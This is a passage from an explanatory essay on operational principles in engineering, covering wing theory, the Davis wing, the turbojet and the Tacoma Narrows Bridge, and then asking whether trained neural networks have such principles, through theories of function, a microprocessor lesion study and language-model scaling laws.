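Starr, in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a review of Bloor's book, calls the popular explanation of lift incorrect. That explanation holds that air speeds up over the top of a wing because the curved path is longer. But air that divides at the front of a wing need not reach the back at the same time, and flat wings produce lift too.

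Cayley's sail of 200 square feet, which met the air at six degrees and 35 feet per second, provides a way to compare the two theories. If the sail is 40 feet long and 5 feet wide, circulation theory gives a lift of about 190 pounds, close to Cayley's own figure of 199. Rayleigh's formula for the push on a flat plate of area A in discontinuous flow is

R = ρV²A × π sin α/(4 + π sin α)

which gives about 44 pounds. A real wing of this shape would lift perhaps a fifth less than 190 pounds, because air escapes round its tips, but that is still more than three times Rayleigh's figure. His formula comes closer to the truth once a wing tilts so steeply that the air really does break away, which is also where circulation theory fails.

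British experts found the faults in their own theory but still resisted the German one, circulation theory, for more than a decade. According to Bloor's project page at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, they knew about it but found it "unattractive and unhelpful". A Cambridge physicist could reasonably object that the theory treated air as frictionless but relied on friction to start the circulation, since circulation around a wing can never begin in a frictionless fluid that starts from rest. Bloor suggests that the dispute lasted because most of the British experts were mathematical physicists, while most of the Germans were mathematically trained engineers, who were readier to accept a calculation that worked.

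Flying magazine's review of the same book observes that manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings produce lift. They knew from Cayley's principle what a wing was for, and they could measure in wind tunnels how well a particular wing did it. Neither kind of knowledge depended on who was right about circulation, so they did not wait for that dispute to be settled.

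When designers did adopt the theory, they used it mainly to choose a wing's outline seen from above. A wing of limited length leaves a trail of whirling air behind its tips, and the energy in that trail has to come from the engine. Prandtl's version of the theory let engineers calculate this energy, which is lowest when the lift falls off towards the tips in the shape of an ellipse. The Spitfire, a British fighter of the Second World War, had an elliptical wing partly for other reasons. Air & Space's *The Perfect Airplane Wing* reports that its designers also wanted a thin wing and had to fit four machine guns into each side, which a thin wing with straight edges could not hold.

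Theory was much less help with the wing's cross-section, where friction matters more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Classical aerofoil theory* derives zero drag for an ideal wing of any shape, so designers can't use the theory to choose a section with low drag. Engineers relied on measurement and sometimes on convenience. According to *Flying*, Virginius Clark produced a very popular section in 1922 by flattening most of the underside of a German one, which made wings easier to build.

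Vincenti also found a case in which theory misled engineers. An aeroplane disturbed in steady flight may slowly rise and fall, and mathematicians had worked out how to calculate this oscillation. In a passage from his 1990 book, reproduced in the collection *eng qua eng*, he writes that concern with it "blinded" the aeronautical community for a quarter of a century. Engineers eventually learned from pilots that other qualities of an aircraft mattered more.

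### A good wing from a bad theory

David R. Davis, a self-taught American aerodynamicist, designed a wing section from his own theory. War on the Rocks traces his idea to watching drops of water fall, while Vincenti's article *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design* traces it to the Magnus effect, the sideways force on a spinning cylinder in a wind. That force comes from circulation, but Davis did not develop a theory of circulation. He based a complicated geometrical construction on the effect, and in Vincenti's judgement the construction "had no valid basis in fluid mechanics".

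The construction produced a family of sections that varied with the values of certain constants. Davis had no wind tunnel, so from 1935 to 1937 he mounted models above the roof of a borrowed Packard and photographed the pressure gauges as he drove at speed. He decided that finding the best section this way would take the rest of his life. He later said that he had sat in a chair for three days and concluded "on theoretical grounds," which he did not specify, that the best values were plus one and minus one.

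In 1937 the Consolidated Aircraft Corporation tested a Davis model against one of its own in the California Institute of Technology's wind tunnel. The Davis model did so well that Clark Millikan, who reported on the tests, first suspected a mistake. His staff measured both models again, polished Consolidated's model to the same finish as the Davis model, and repeated the Davis test twice. The advantage remained. At the lift needed for long-range flight, the Davis wing had about 10 per cent less drag. Its lift also increased 7 to 13 per cent more per degree of tilt than that of most wings the tunnel had tested, and Millikan could not explain why.

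Consolidated licensed the section and used it on the B-24, which became the most numerous American bomber of the Second World War. The section probably had low drag because its shape kept the air next to the surface flowing in smooth layers, called laminar flow, over more of the wing than usual. Dreese, in *Laminar Airfoils Made Easy*, calls the low drag an accident. Later designers sought laminar flow on purpose.

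The bomber's success is weak evidence for the wing section, because laminar flow depends on a very clean surface and wings in service collect dents, dirt and insects. Millikan also worried that the advantage came from the small size of the models and would disappear on a full-sized aircraft. Consolidated was still justified in preferring a wing that had done better in repeated tests. But Davis's equations gave its engineers no good reason to expect the same advantage from another wing section in the same family. They would have needed another test or the correct explanation to expect that.

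### The turbojet and presumptive anomaly

Engineers can sometimes use theory to find a device's limit before it fails. Edward Constant calls this presumptive anomaly. It occurs when the accepted type of device still works well, but scientific knowledge implies that it will work badly under some future condition or that a radically different type will do much better. Constant's main example is the propeller.

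The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while it goes round. If the aircraft flies at speed V and a propeller of diameter D makes n turns per second, the tip meets the air at a speed of

√(V² + (πnD)²)

In 1930, when hardly anything flew faster than 250 miles an hour, an engineer could predict that propellers would lose efficiency at 500. The prediction needs both the operational principle of the propeller and the theory of high-speed flow. A propeller blade is a rotating wing, and the drag of a wing rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 995 feet per second at 30,000 feet. If a propeller ten feet across turns 1,400 times a minute, rotation alone moves its tips at 733 feet per second. The tips meet the air at about 820 feet per second when the aircraft flies at 250 miles an hour, and at about 1,040 feet per second when it flies at 500.

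A turbojet has no propeller. A compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves at high speed and pushes the aircraft forward. Constant argued that the engine came from a few people who foresaw that conventional aircraft would reach a limit. Virginia Dawson disputes this in NASA's *Engines and Innovation*, where she found little evidence that trouble at the propeller tips influenced the engine's two independent inventors, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany. The turbojet's simplicity attracted both men at a time when piston engines were becoming extremely complicated. Whittle had also reasoned that cold air at high altitude and the aircraft's own speed would make a turbine more efficient in flight than on the ground.

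Dawson's objection is about what motivated the inventors, and her evidence on that is better than Constant's general argument. But the objection does not refute the idea of presumptive anomaly, since the limit on propellers was real and calculable whether or not Whittle had it in mind.

Other engineers had used theory to reach the opposite conclusion. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that a jet would burn four or five times as much fuel as a propeller and piston engine, and saw "no prospect whatsoever" of its being practical. NASA's *Exploring Unknown Technology* places the error in his assumptions, such as the great weight of the turbine, and not in his analysis. He had also assumed a top speed of 250 miles an hour. The share of a jet's mechanical energy that goes into moving the aircraft is approximately

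2V/(V + V_jet)

where V_jet is the speed of the exhaust relative to the aircraft. With an exhaust at 2,000 feet per second, the share is 31 per cent at 250 miles an hour and 54 per cent at 500. American engineers mostly accepted Buckingham's verdict until 1939, when a group at Langley began to redo his calculation for the higher speed. Von Ohain's engine flew in August of that year.

The gas turbine also shows how little use a principle can be by itself. A British inventor patented one in the late eighteenth century, but a useful aircraft engine needed efficient compressors and metals that stayed strong while red-hot, and engineers had to develop these by trial. General Electric had worked on turbines driven by engine exhaust since 1917, and some exploded during tests before the company had suitable alloys. Its experience with turbines was one reason the US Army chose it to copy Whittle's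 engine in 1941. Even with his drawings and an engine to examine, its engineers found the job difficult.

### Whether principles extrapolate and rules do not

An operational principle may appear to remain reliable in new conditions while an empirical rule does not. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State seems to be an example of an empirical rule failing in this way. It opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, but its deck was only 39 feet wide. The girders that stiffened the deck were 8 feet deep, or one foot of depth for every 350 feet of span, compared with one for every 168 on the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier.

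Designers had been making suspension bridges more slender for decades, and the bridges had carried their traffic safely. Theory also justified the trend, because the weight of a long bridge helps hold its cables in shape, so the deck needs less stiffness to support traffic. The theory was correct about traffic but left out how a moving deck interacts with the wind. On the day the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, its deck began to twist about once every five seconds. The twisting changed the force of the wind on the deck, and each twist took in more energy than friction removed. Many physics textbooks instead say that the deck shed whirlpools of air in time with its natural rhythm. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan pointed out in 1991 that such whirlpools would have formed about once a second, far too often to match the twisting.

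The designers also had an operational principle. Cables carry the deck's weight to the towers and anchorages, and the girders spread the load of the traffic. This was true, but it omitted another function of the girders, which is to stop the wind from twisting the deck. Nineteenth-century engineers had known about the danger because storms had wrecked several suspension bridges, including one at Wheeling in 1854. Once designers stopped counting wind resistance among the girders' functions, the girders looked larger than necessary. So an operational principle that omits a function can mislead engineers in the same place a rule would. Even with the full list of functions, the designers would not have known how stiff to make the deck. For the replacement bridge, engineers tested models in a wind tunnel and chose open trusses 33 feet deep.

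The model that Watt repaired is a clearer counterexample, because the list of its parts and their functions was complete. It worked on the same principle as a full-sized Newcomen engine, yet it could hardly keep going. Its cylinder was about 2 inches across, compared with 21 inches for the engine of 1712. A narrower cylinder has more wall for each cubic inch of steam, and the model had about ten times as much, so its cold walls condensed a far larger share of the steam at every stroke. Nobody could tell from the four steps listed earlier that size matters, and Watt needed measurements of heat to find out why it does.

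Some rules, however, hold far beyond the cases that produced them. Hammack (2021) describes a rule medieval masons inherited from late antiquity, that a wall supporting an arch should be a little thicker than a fifth of the arch's span. Builders had used it for the Pantheon and Hagia Sophia, and masons applied it to cathedrals of a very different design. A head mason who could not calculate a ratio found the thickness with a rope laid along the template for the arch.

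The masons had no means of explaining why the rule works at many sizes. If every dimension of an arch and its walls doubles, the weight of each part and the sideways push of the arch become eight times as great. Because the distances also double, the tendency of the push to tip the wall over and that of the wall's weight to keep it upright both become sixteen times as great, so the wall is just as stable as before. The stress in the stone doubles, but stone in a cathedral wall usually carries only a small part of the load that would crush it.

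An engineer who knows this can also predict where the rule will fail. It fails when a building is so large that the stone at the bottom starts to crush. It can also fail for a flatter arch, which pushes harder against its walls than a taller arch of the same span and weight. A mason who knew only the fraction would not have made those walls any thicker.

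## Whether a system that nobody designed in detail can have an operational principle

Newcomen chose the main parts of his steam engine and knew what each one was for, but nobody chose the values of the 79,510 adjustable numbers in the digit-reading network, so it is not obvious that the network has an operational principle. This report extends Polanyi's and Vincenti's idea by applying it to trained networks.

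### Operational principles in software

An ordinary computer program is an intermediate case, since it has no gears or pistons but people wrote every line of it. Michael Jackson, who explained the pendulum clock, applies Polanyi's term to systems in which a computer interacts with the physical and human world, and he counts that world as part of the device. In a system that controls the lifts in a building, the parts include the shafts, doors, motors and passengers as well as the software. An explanation of how it works might begin with a passenger pressing a button, after which the software starts a motor, the motor moves a car, and the software stops the car at the right floor. Jackson would likewise judge a radiotherapy system by whether patients receive the prescribed doses, which nobody can tell from the software alone.

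He treats each feature of a large system as a separate device, and the features can interfere with one another. Telephone engineers met this problem in the late twentieth century with features such as call forwarding and call barring. For example, a company might bar its telephones from dialling expensive numbers, but an employee could set one to forward incoming calls to such a number. Someone could explain each feature correctly and still not foresee what the two do together.

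Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist and Michael Jackson's son, uses the term differently. On his website Essence of Software, he describes a product's operational principle as a typical scenario of use. With a traditional lift, a person calls the lift, enters, selects a floor and gets out. With some modern lifts, the person selects the floor in the lobby and enters the lift that the system assigns. For a video meeting, someone creates the meeting and starts it, other people join, and the host ends it. Someone could also start a meeting that nobody joins, but Daniel Jackson doesn't count that scenario as the operational principle because it is no use to anyone.

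Success matters in Daniel Jackson's sense of the term, as it did in Polanyi's, but the scenario leaves out the mechanism that moves the lift. A lift that hangs from cables and one that a hydraulic ram pushes up can therefore have the same operational principle in Jackson's sense and different ones in Polanyi's. In Jackson's sense, the digit reader's principle is that a person supplies an image and gets back a digit. Every user already knows this, so only Polanyi's sense raises a difficulty for trained networks.

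### A reason for every part

In his 1954 lecture *Rules of Rightness*, Polanyi held that a machine's purpose and operational principle explain why it has the parts it does, such as a clock's escapement. If one of the digit reader's weights is 0.38, nobody can give that kind of reason for it and can say only that training left it at that value.

"Reason" could mean a designer's motive for including a part, or it could mean what the part contributes to the machine's purpose, however it got there. The two coincide in most machines, but they differ in one of Polanyi's examples. In 1663 the Marquis of Worcester described a wheel that was supposed to turn forever as weights on its rim descended one after another. He had a motive for including the weights, but they could not keep the wheel turning, because that would have violated the conservation of energy. A designer's motives are therefore not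 enough to give a part a function.

They may not be necessary either. Polanyi noted that patent law dates an invention from when someone first clearly formulates its principle or first puts it into practice. This allows for a machine that works before anyone has stated how. He did insist that a machine's purpose must belong to some person. The digit reader meets that condition because people want the digits read, although nobody assigned functions to its parts.

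### Hearts, crystals and weights

Biology raises the same question. In "Life's Irreducible Structure", Polanyi grouped the body's organs with machine parts, and observed that an organ puzzles physiologists until they discover how it benefits the organism. Nobody designed the heart, but an account of its chambers and valves can pass the four-part test just as well as an account of any pump.

Polanyi admitted that the comparison is weaker because nobody shapes organs as engineers shape machine parts. He treated DNA as a partial substitute for the engineer, describing it as a blueprint of the growing organism. In his view, DNA could work as a blueprint regardless of how it originated. It can carry a code as long as chemical forces do not determine the order of its units, just as the chemistry of ink and paper does not determine the order of the words on a page. A crystal cannot carry a code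 in this way because its pattern is the arrangement with the lowest energy.

The weights satisfy Polanyi's condition because a memory chip could hold any other 79,510 numbers equally well. Training may look like the formation of a crystal, since gradient descent adjusts the weights until the loss is low. But people defined the loss, and the hardware has no physical tendency towards low values of it.

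The comparison with organs is weaker in other ways. The same training recipe produces different weights from a different random start, so the recipe does not specify the network in detail. Hearts also have visible edges and look much alike from one person to the next, so anatomists could name their parts before anyone knew what the parts did. A network has layers and units, but these may not match its division into functions, since a function may be spread over many units that each contribute to other functions as well.

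### Wright: functions explain why a part is there

Philosophers have tried to define function in a way that does not depend on a designer. Larry Wright's 1973 article on the subject changed the direction of the whole debate, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

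A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive. The noise did not help them survive, so only pumping is a function of the heart.

This definition suits gradient descent quite well. When training changes a weight from 0.40 to 0.38, it does so because the slope indicates that the change will reduce the loss. The definition also identifies some weights that have no function. For a unit in the first layer, and a single image,

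slope for w₁ = x₁ × (slope for the unit's total)

where the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Suppose that x₁ is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black, and therefore zero, in every training image. The slope for w₁ is then always zero, and the weight keeps its random starting value to the end of training. It is not there because of anything it does.

For the other weights, the definition helps less than it seems to. Every useful weight lowered the loss, just as hearts and kidneys both helped an animal's ancestors to survive. To tell one job from another, a researcher has to find out how a particular group of weights lowered the loss, and a record of the updates does not contain that information. The history can also mislead, because a group of units may have been useful early in training and become redundant when others began doing the same job, much as a blind cave fish has the remains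 of eyes that its ancestors used.

Gradient descent also differs from natural selection. Selection acts on many animals, some of which leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network by calculating how slightly different weights would perform. Buller's *Etiological Theories of Function* (1998) distinguishes two versions of Wright's approach. The strong version says a trait has a function only if selection favoured it over alternatives. The weak version, which Buller prefers, requires only that the trait helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and so contributed to its own inheritance. The weak version is easier to extend to a network because it does not require competing alternatives, although a weight has only earlier values, not ancestors.

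### Cummins: functions explain what the whole can do

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the assumption that a function must explain why a part exists. He thought that scientists refer to functions mainly to explain what a larger system can do. An assembly line can produce a car, for example, because each worker or machine can complete one simpler task and the line puts the tasks in the right order. In slightly simplified form, his definition is that a part x of a system s has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of how s can do G, if

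1. x can do F in s, and
2. the explanation accounts adequately for s's ability to do G, partly by relying on x's ability to do F.

Cummins imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic floor. Local people had used its shadow to tell the time for centuries, and a visitor assumed someone had built it as a sundial. The visitor was right that the stone's function was to show the time, even though nobody had put it there for that purpose. By the same reasoning, five units that help the digit reader distinguish 4s from 9s have that function whatever process set their weights.

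McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, objects that Cummins misrepresented how evolutionary explanations use functions when he called a part's history irrelevant. McClamrock suggests using history to constrain the analysis. Researchers who have saved a network's weights from several stages of training can apply this by checking whether the loss fell as a supposed mechanism formed.

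Cummins's definition may allow too many functions. He considered an accurate explanation of the circulatory system's noise, in which each organ contributes its own sound and the heart supplies the throb, but it would be odd to conclude that the heart's function is to throb audibly. Cummins replied that an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises meets none of these criteria well, though he accepted that all three are matters of degree.

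One unhelpful explanation of the digit reader meets these criteria very well. It describes the network as units that each multiply, add and apply a fixed function, organised by 79,510 numbers. These operations are far simpler than reading and quite unlike it, and the organisation is very complex. The explanation is also correct, and anyone with a computer could use it to predict every mistake the network will make.

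It is still not an operational principle. It gives all the units the same job, which is like explaining a clock by saying that every gear turns. It also applies only to one set of weights. Polanyi said that operational principles must be as abstract as possible, and compared them to rules of algebra, which hold whatever numbers replace the letters. An operational principle for the digit reader would have to pick out larger parts with different jobs, and it should still hold after at least small changes in the weights. Cummins's definition allows for such parts but does not guarantee that the network has any.

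Despite this, Cummins offers the better guide to operational principles, because they concern how a device works, not how it came to exist. Under his definition, a trained network can have an operational principle without having a designer. Whether a particular network has one depends on how its calculation is organised.

### From what a device does to what it is for

In *Technological Explanations*, Peter Kroes uses Newcomen's engine to reach a conclusion like Polanyi's, that a physical explanation does not determine a device's purpose. The explanation implies that the engine moves the pump rods up and down, but not that its function is to move them. The same engine could drive spinning machines through a flywheel, which would change its function without changing anything inside it.

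Kroes describes how engineers connect a device's structure to its purpose in practice. They work out from the structure what the device will do. Separately, they translate the purpose into a specification, such as the kind of up-and-down motion a mine's pumps need, and compare the device's expected behavior with it. In machine learning, the loss serves as the specification.

Meeting the specification does not prove that a device serves the purpose. Even if every pumping engine must have a certain motion, something with that motion need not be a pumping engine. Suppose all the 7s in the training images came from one office that used greyer paper. A network could achieve a low loss by detecting the grey, and would then misread a 7 on white paper. The loss on similar images would not reveal this problem, but an account of what the network's parts respond to would.

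Archaeologists face a similar problem when they infer a stone tool's use from its shape. They look for the use that best explains the shape, and Kroes points out that this is not a deduction, since one shape can serve several uses. Researchers who study a trained network have to make the same kind of inference about its parts.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a device works, using one whose workings were already known. The device was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic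 circuit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An analysis would have succeeded if it had recovered this hierarchy.

Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped the connections of all 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. Jonas and Kording simulated the processor starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the state of every transistor.

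They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385, some of which stopped only one game. These transistors carry out small steps in general operations such as addition, and only one of the three games happened to depend on them while starting up. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

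The other methods also produced results that were real but easy to misread:

- Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording displayed five of them and knew that none was directly related to that brightness.
- A statistical test of whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. During Pitfall, it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
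- A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns found some that matched the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could identify these because they already had a list of the chip's signals.

None of this revealed the cycle in which the processor fetches, decodes and carries out instructions. Someone who removes parts from a simulated clock has a much better chance of learning how it works, because a clock has few parts, each with its own job, and only one result to watch. On a processor, almost any program uses the same transistors, and starting a game involves many operations at once.

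A lesion that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Cummins pointed out that a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste even though the right one can remove enough on its own. Similarly, some of the 1,565 transistors may have been useful for operations that the three games did not need or that another part could perform.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that processors differ greatly from brains and that newer methods might do better. They thought lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. They also suggested that someone who understood binary numbers might be able to search for an adder directly. Researchers can do both with a trained network, since they choose its inputs and can look for a computation they suspect it performs. The experiment is a good reason to distrust conclusions that rest on ablation alone, but it doesn't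 suggest that trained networks lack operational principles, because the microprocessor had one that the methods failed to reveal.

### Which device needs explaining

"How does the digit reader work?" can be a question about any of three devices:

| Device | Purpose | Parts | Origin of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | To find weights that give a low loss | Data, loss, calculation of slopes, updates | People choose them |
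| Architecture | To provide a calculation that training can fit to the task | Layers, units, connections | People choose them |
| Trained network | To read digits | Groups of units with different jobs, if there are any | Training forms them within the architecture |

An operational principle for the training procedure or the architecture is not an operational principle for the trained network. John Wilkinson's boring machine made the cylinders for Watt's engines, and a mechanic could have explained exactly how it cut an accurate cylinder without knowing why the engine needed a separate condenser. Similarly, an explanation of gradient descent covers how the network got its weights but not how the network uses them to recognize a digit. The architecture can't recognize digits either while its weights are random, so an account of it can explain at most which calculations the trained network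 can perform.

### Lillicrap and Kording on the training recipe

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and all the training examples, and asks what it would mean to understand one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, answered that people best understand a network through its objective, architecture and learning rule. Their argument has four main steps:

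1. A meaningful understanding of something requires a compact description of it.
2. A network that matches people at complicated tasks has to contain a great deal of information about the world.
3. Most of that information cannot be compressed very far.
4. The objective, architecture and learning rule fit into a few pages of code.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrated the first three steps with games and balloons. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs, although people have long written instruction books about it. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no principle would let anyone derive such facts from a few others. Lillicrap and Kording also cited attempts to shrink networks that recognise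 photographs. These attempts could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

They added that someone with the recipe can change it to build a network for another purpose, whereas someone with only the weights can do little except repeat the original task. Even so, they accepted that someone might one day find a compact description of a trained network, and they expected that programmers could then write a powerful image-recognition network without training it.

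Their point about information is convincing, but they ask for more than an operational principle. An encyclopedia contains thousands of facts that nobody could reduce to a few rules, but it is easy to explain how it works. The entries are in alphabetical order, so a reader can look one up without reading the rest. Similarly, a short account could explain how a network stores and retrieves facts about balloons without listing the facts. Being able to write the network by hand is also too strict a test. Cayley's principle of the aeroplane was correct, but nobody could have built a good wing from it without many measurements.

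A recipe also cannot explain differences between networks that share it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then rather suddenly begins to give correct answers to new ones. Only the weights change, while the objective, architecture and learning rule stay the same, so explaining why the later network succeeds where the earlier one failed requires describing what the weights do.

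During this change, the network usually becomes simpler by measures such as the length of its shortest description. It seems to replace its stored examples with something more compact. This is evidence that a trained network can have a short description, but the best-known cases of grokking involve small tasks such as arithmetic on a limited set of numbers. Lillicrap and Kording already expected compact models when the subject is simple, so answering their doubts about networks that handle the full variety of photographs or language depends on what researchers find inside those networks.

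### Knowledge in a network and knowledge about it

A network can contain knowledge of a subject while nobody knows how the network works. Suppose an engineer trained one on Durand and Lesley's measurements to predict a propeller's efficiency from its shape, its rotation rate and the flying speed. The weights would hold much of the information in the original tables, and the engineer could use the network to choose propellers within the tested range. The engineer would have an empirical design rule for propellers but no operational principle for the network.

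A researcher might then examine the network and find one group of units that calculates the advance ratio, V/(nD), and another that uses the result to look up a value on something like an efficiency curve. This would be knowledge about the network, and the beginning of an operational principle for it. If nobody had heard of the advance ratio, the discovery might also teach engineers something about propellers. They would still need to test it in a wind tunnel, because the network could have learned a pattern that holds only for the propellers in its training data.

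## The design rules of machine learning

People who train neural networks have to choose many settings that training does not adjust, called hyperparameters, such as how many layers to use, how much text to train on, and how far to move the weights at each step. With a small network, they can search for good settings by training it with a few dozen combinations, often picked at random within sensible ranges, and keeping the one with the lowest loss on examples held out of training. This is parameter variation, and the winning combination is an empirical design rule for networks of that kind.

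This kind of search is too expensive for the largest language models, which developers can usually afford to train only once. They experiment on small models instead and need a way to apply the results to a large one, just as Durand needed a way to apply results from his three-foot propellers to full-size ones.

### Varying the size of a language model

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied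 the network's shape, the length of text it took in at once, and the training batch size.

To test shape, they changed the number of layers and adjusted the width of each layer to keep the total number of weights about the same. Shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size mattered much more. When the networks had plenty of text, the loss L depended on the number of weights N as

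L = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the network grows from one million weights to two million or from 500 million to a billion. This is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its computing budget.

Kaplan and colleagues' method is very like Durand's propeller tests, but Durand used his knowledge of how a propeller's blades act on the air to choose which features to vary. They mostly varied quantities that any network has, such as its size, and wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws.

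They also had no equivalent of Durand's dimensional analysis, which *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues, 2022) recommends for physical systems whose governing equations are unknown. The numbers of weights, tokens and arithmetic operations have no units, and neither does the loss, which is the logarithm of a probability, so dimensional analysis cannot rule out any formula relating them.

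Kaplan and colleagues found a better variable by trial. When they counted every weight, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. When they left out the weights that convert tokens and their positions into numbers, networks of different depths fell on almost the same curve. Plotting propeller results against the advance ratio J has a similar effect, but Durand could derive J from the units, whereas the only argument for leaving out those weights was that the results fell closer to a single curve.

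A model propeller's efficiency also nearly matches that of a full-sized one at the same advance ratio, J. A small network's loss doesn't match a large one's in this way, since people train the large network because its loss will be lower. To predict that loss, they have to extrapolate a trend from smaller networks, which is riskier than carrying over a measured value.

### Dividing a computing budget

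Developers have used scaling laws mainly to decide how to spend a fixed amount of computing. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes roughly

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and working out the slopes takes about four more operations. For the same C, a developer can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on more.

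According to Kaplan and colleagues' fits, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built very large networks. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens of text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found instead that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually during training. A network does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as the training text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so their figures for short training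 came from networks whose learning rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it is and biased the fitted trend towards larger networks. Drifting friction had caused a similar error in Lesley's propeller tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens,

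A/N^α = 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

For Gopher, the same calculation gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, with a similar amount of computing. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss is in the data term, so on these figures its developers should have trained a smaller model on more text.

DeepMind then trained the smaller network, called Chinchilla. It answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. This result supported the formula, though Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer than Gopher, and its weights were stored more precisely during training. These two changes lowered the loss by themselves in a smaller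 network, so the new balance of weights and text probably does not account for all of the improvement.

The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens for every weight. Developers now often depart from it deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run. The rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute and does not include the cost of running the model afterwards.

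### The refit of 2024

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the formula without access to the original data. They recovered 245 of the training runs from a published graph, using the position of each dot for the network's size and computing, and its colour for the loss. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
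|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

For Chinchilla, the new constants predict a loss of 1.97, close to the earlier 1.94, but divide it differently among its terms. The data term is 0.075 instead of 0.163, and most of the difference has moved into E.

One cause was rounding. The 2022 team calculated β as 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. The 2022 team confirmed this. The same fault made the results look far too certain. The team had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how the best network size grows with computing. Besiroglu and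 colleagues calculated that such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

The faulty fit also implied that a network like Chinchilla needs about 70 tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 because two other methods, which found the best size more directly from the training runs, supported that ratio. The refit also gives about 20. The design rule held up because it had this independent support, but the constants in the formula proved much less reliable, and researchers had already used them in theories of why scaling laws hold. Even the corrected fit leaves a wide range for very large runs, from 4 to 40 tokens per weight above 10²⁶ operations.

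### How people fit scaling laws now

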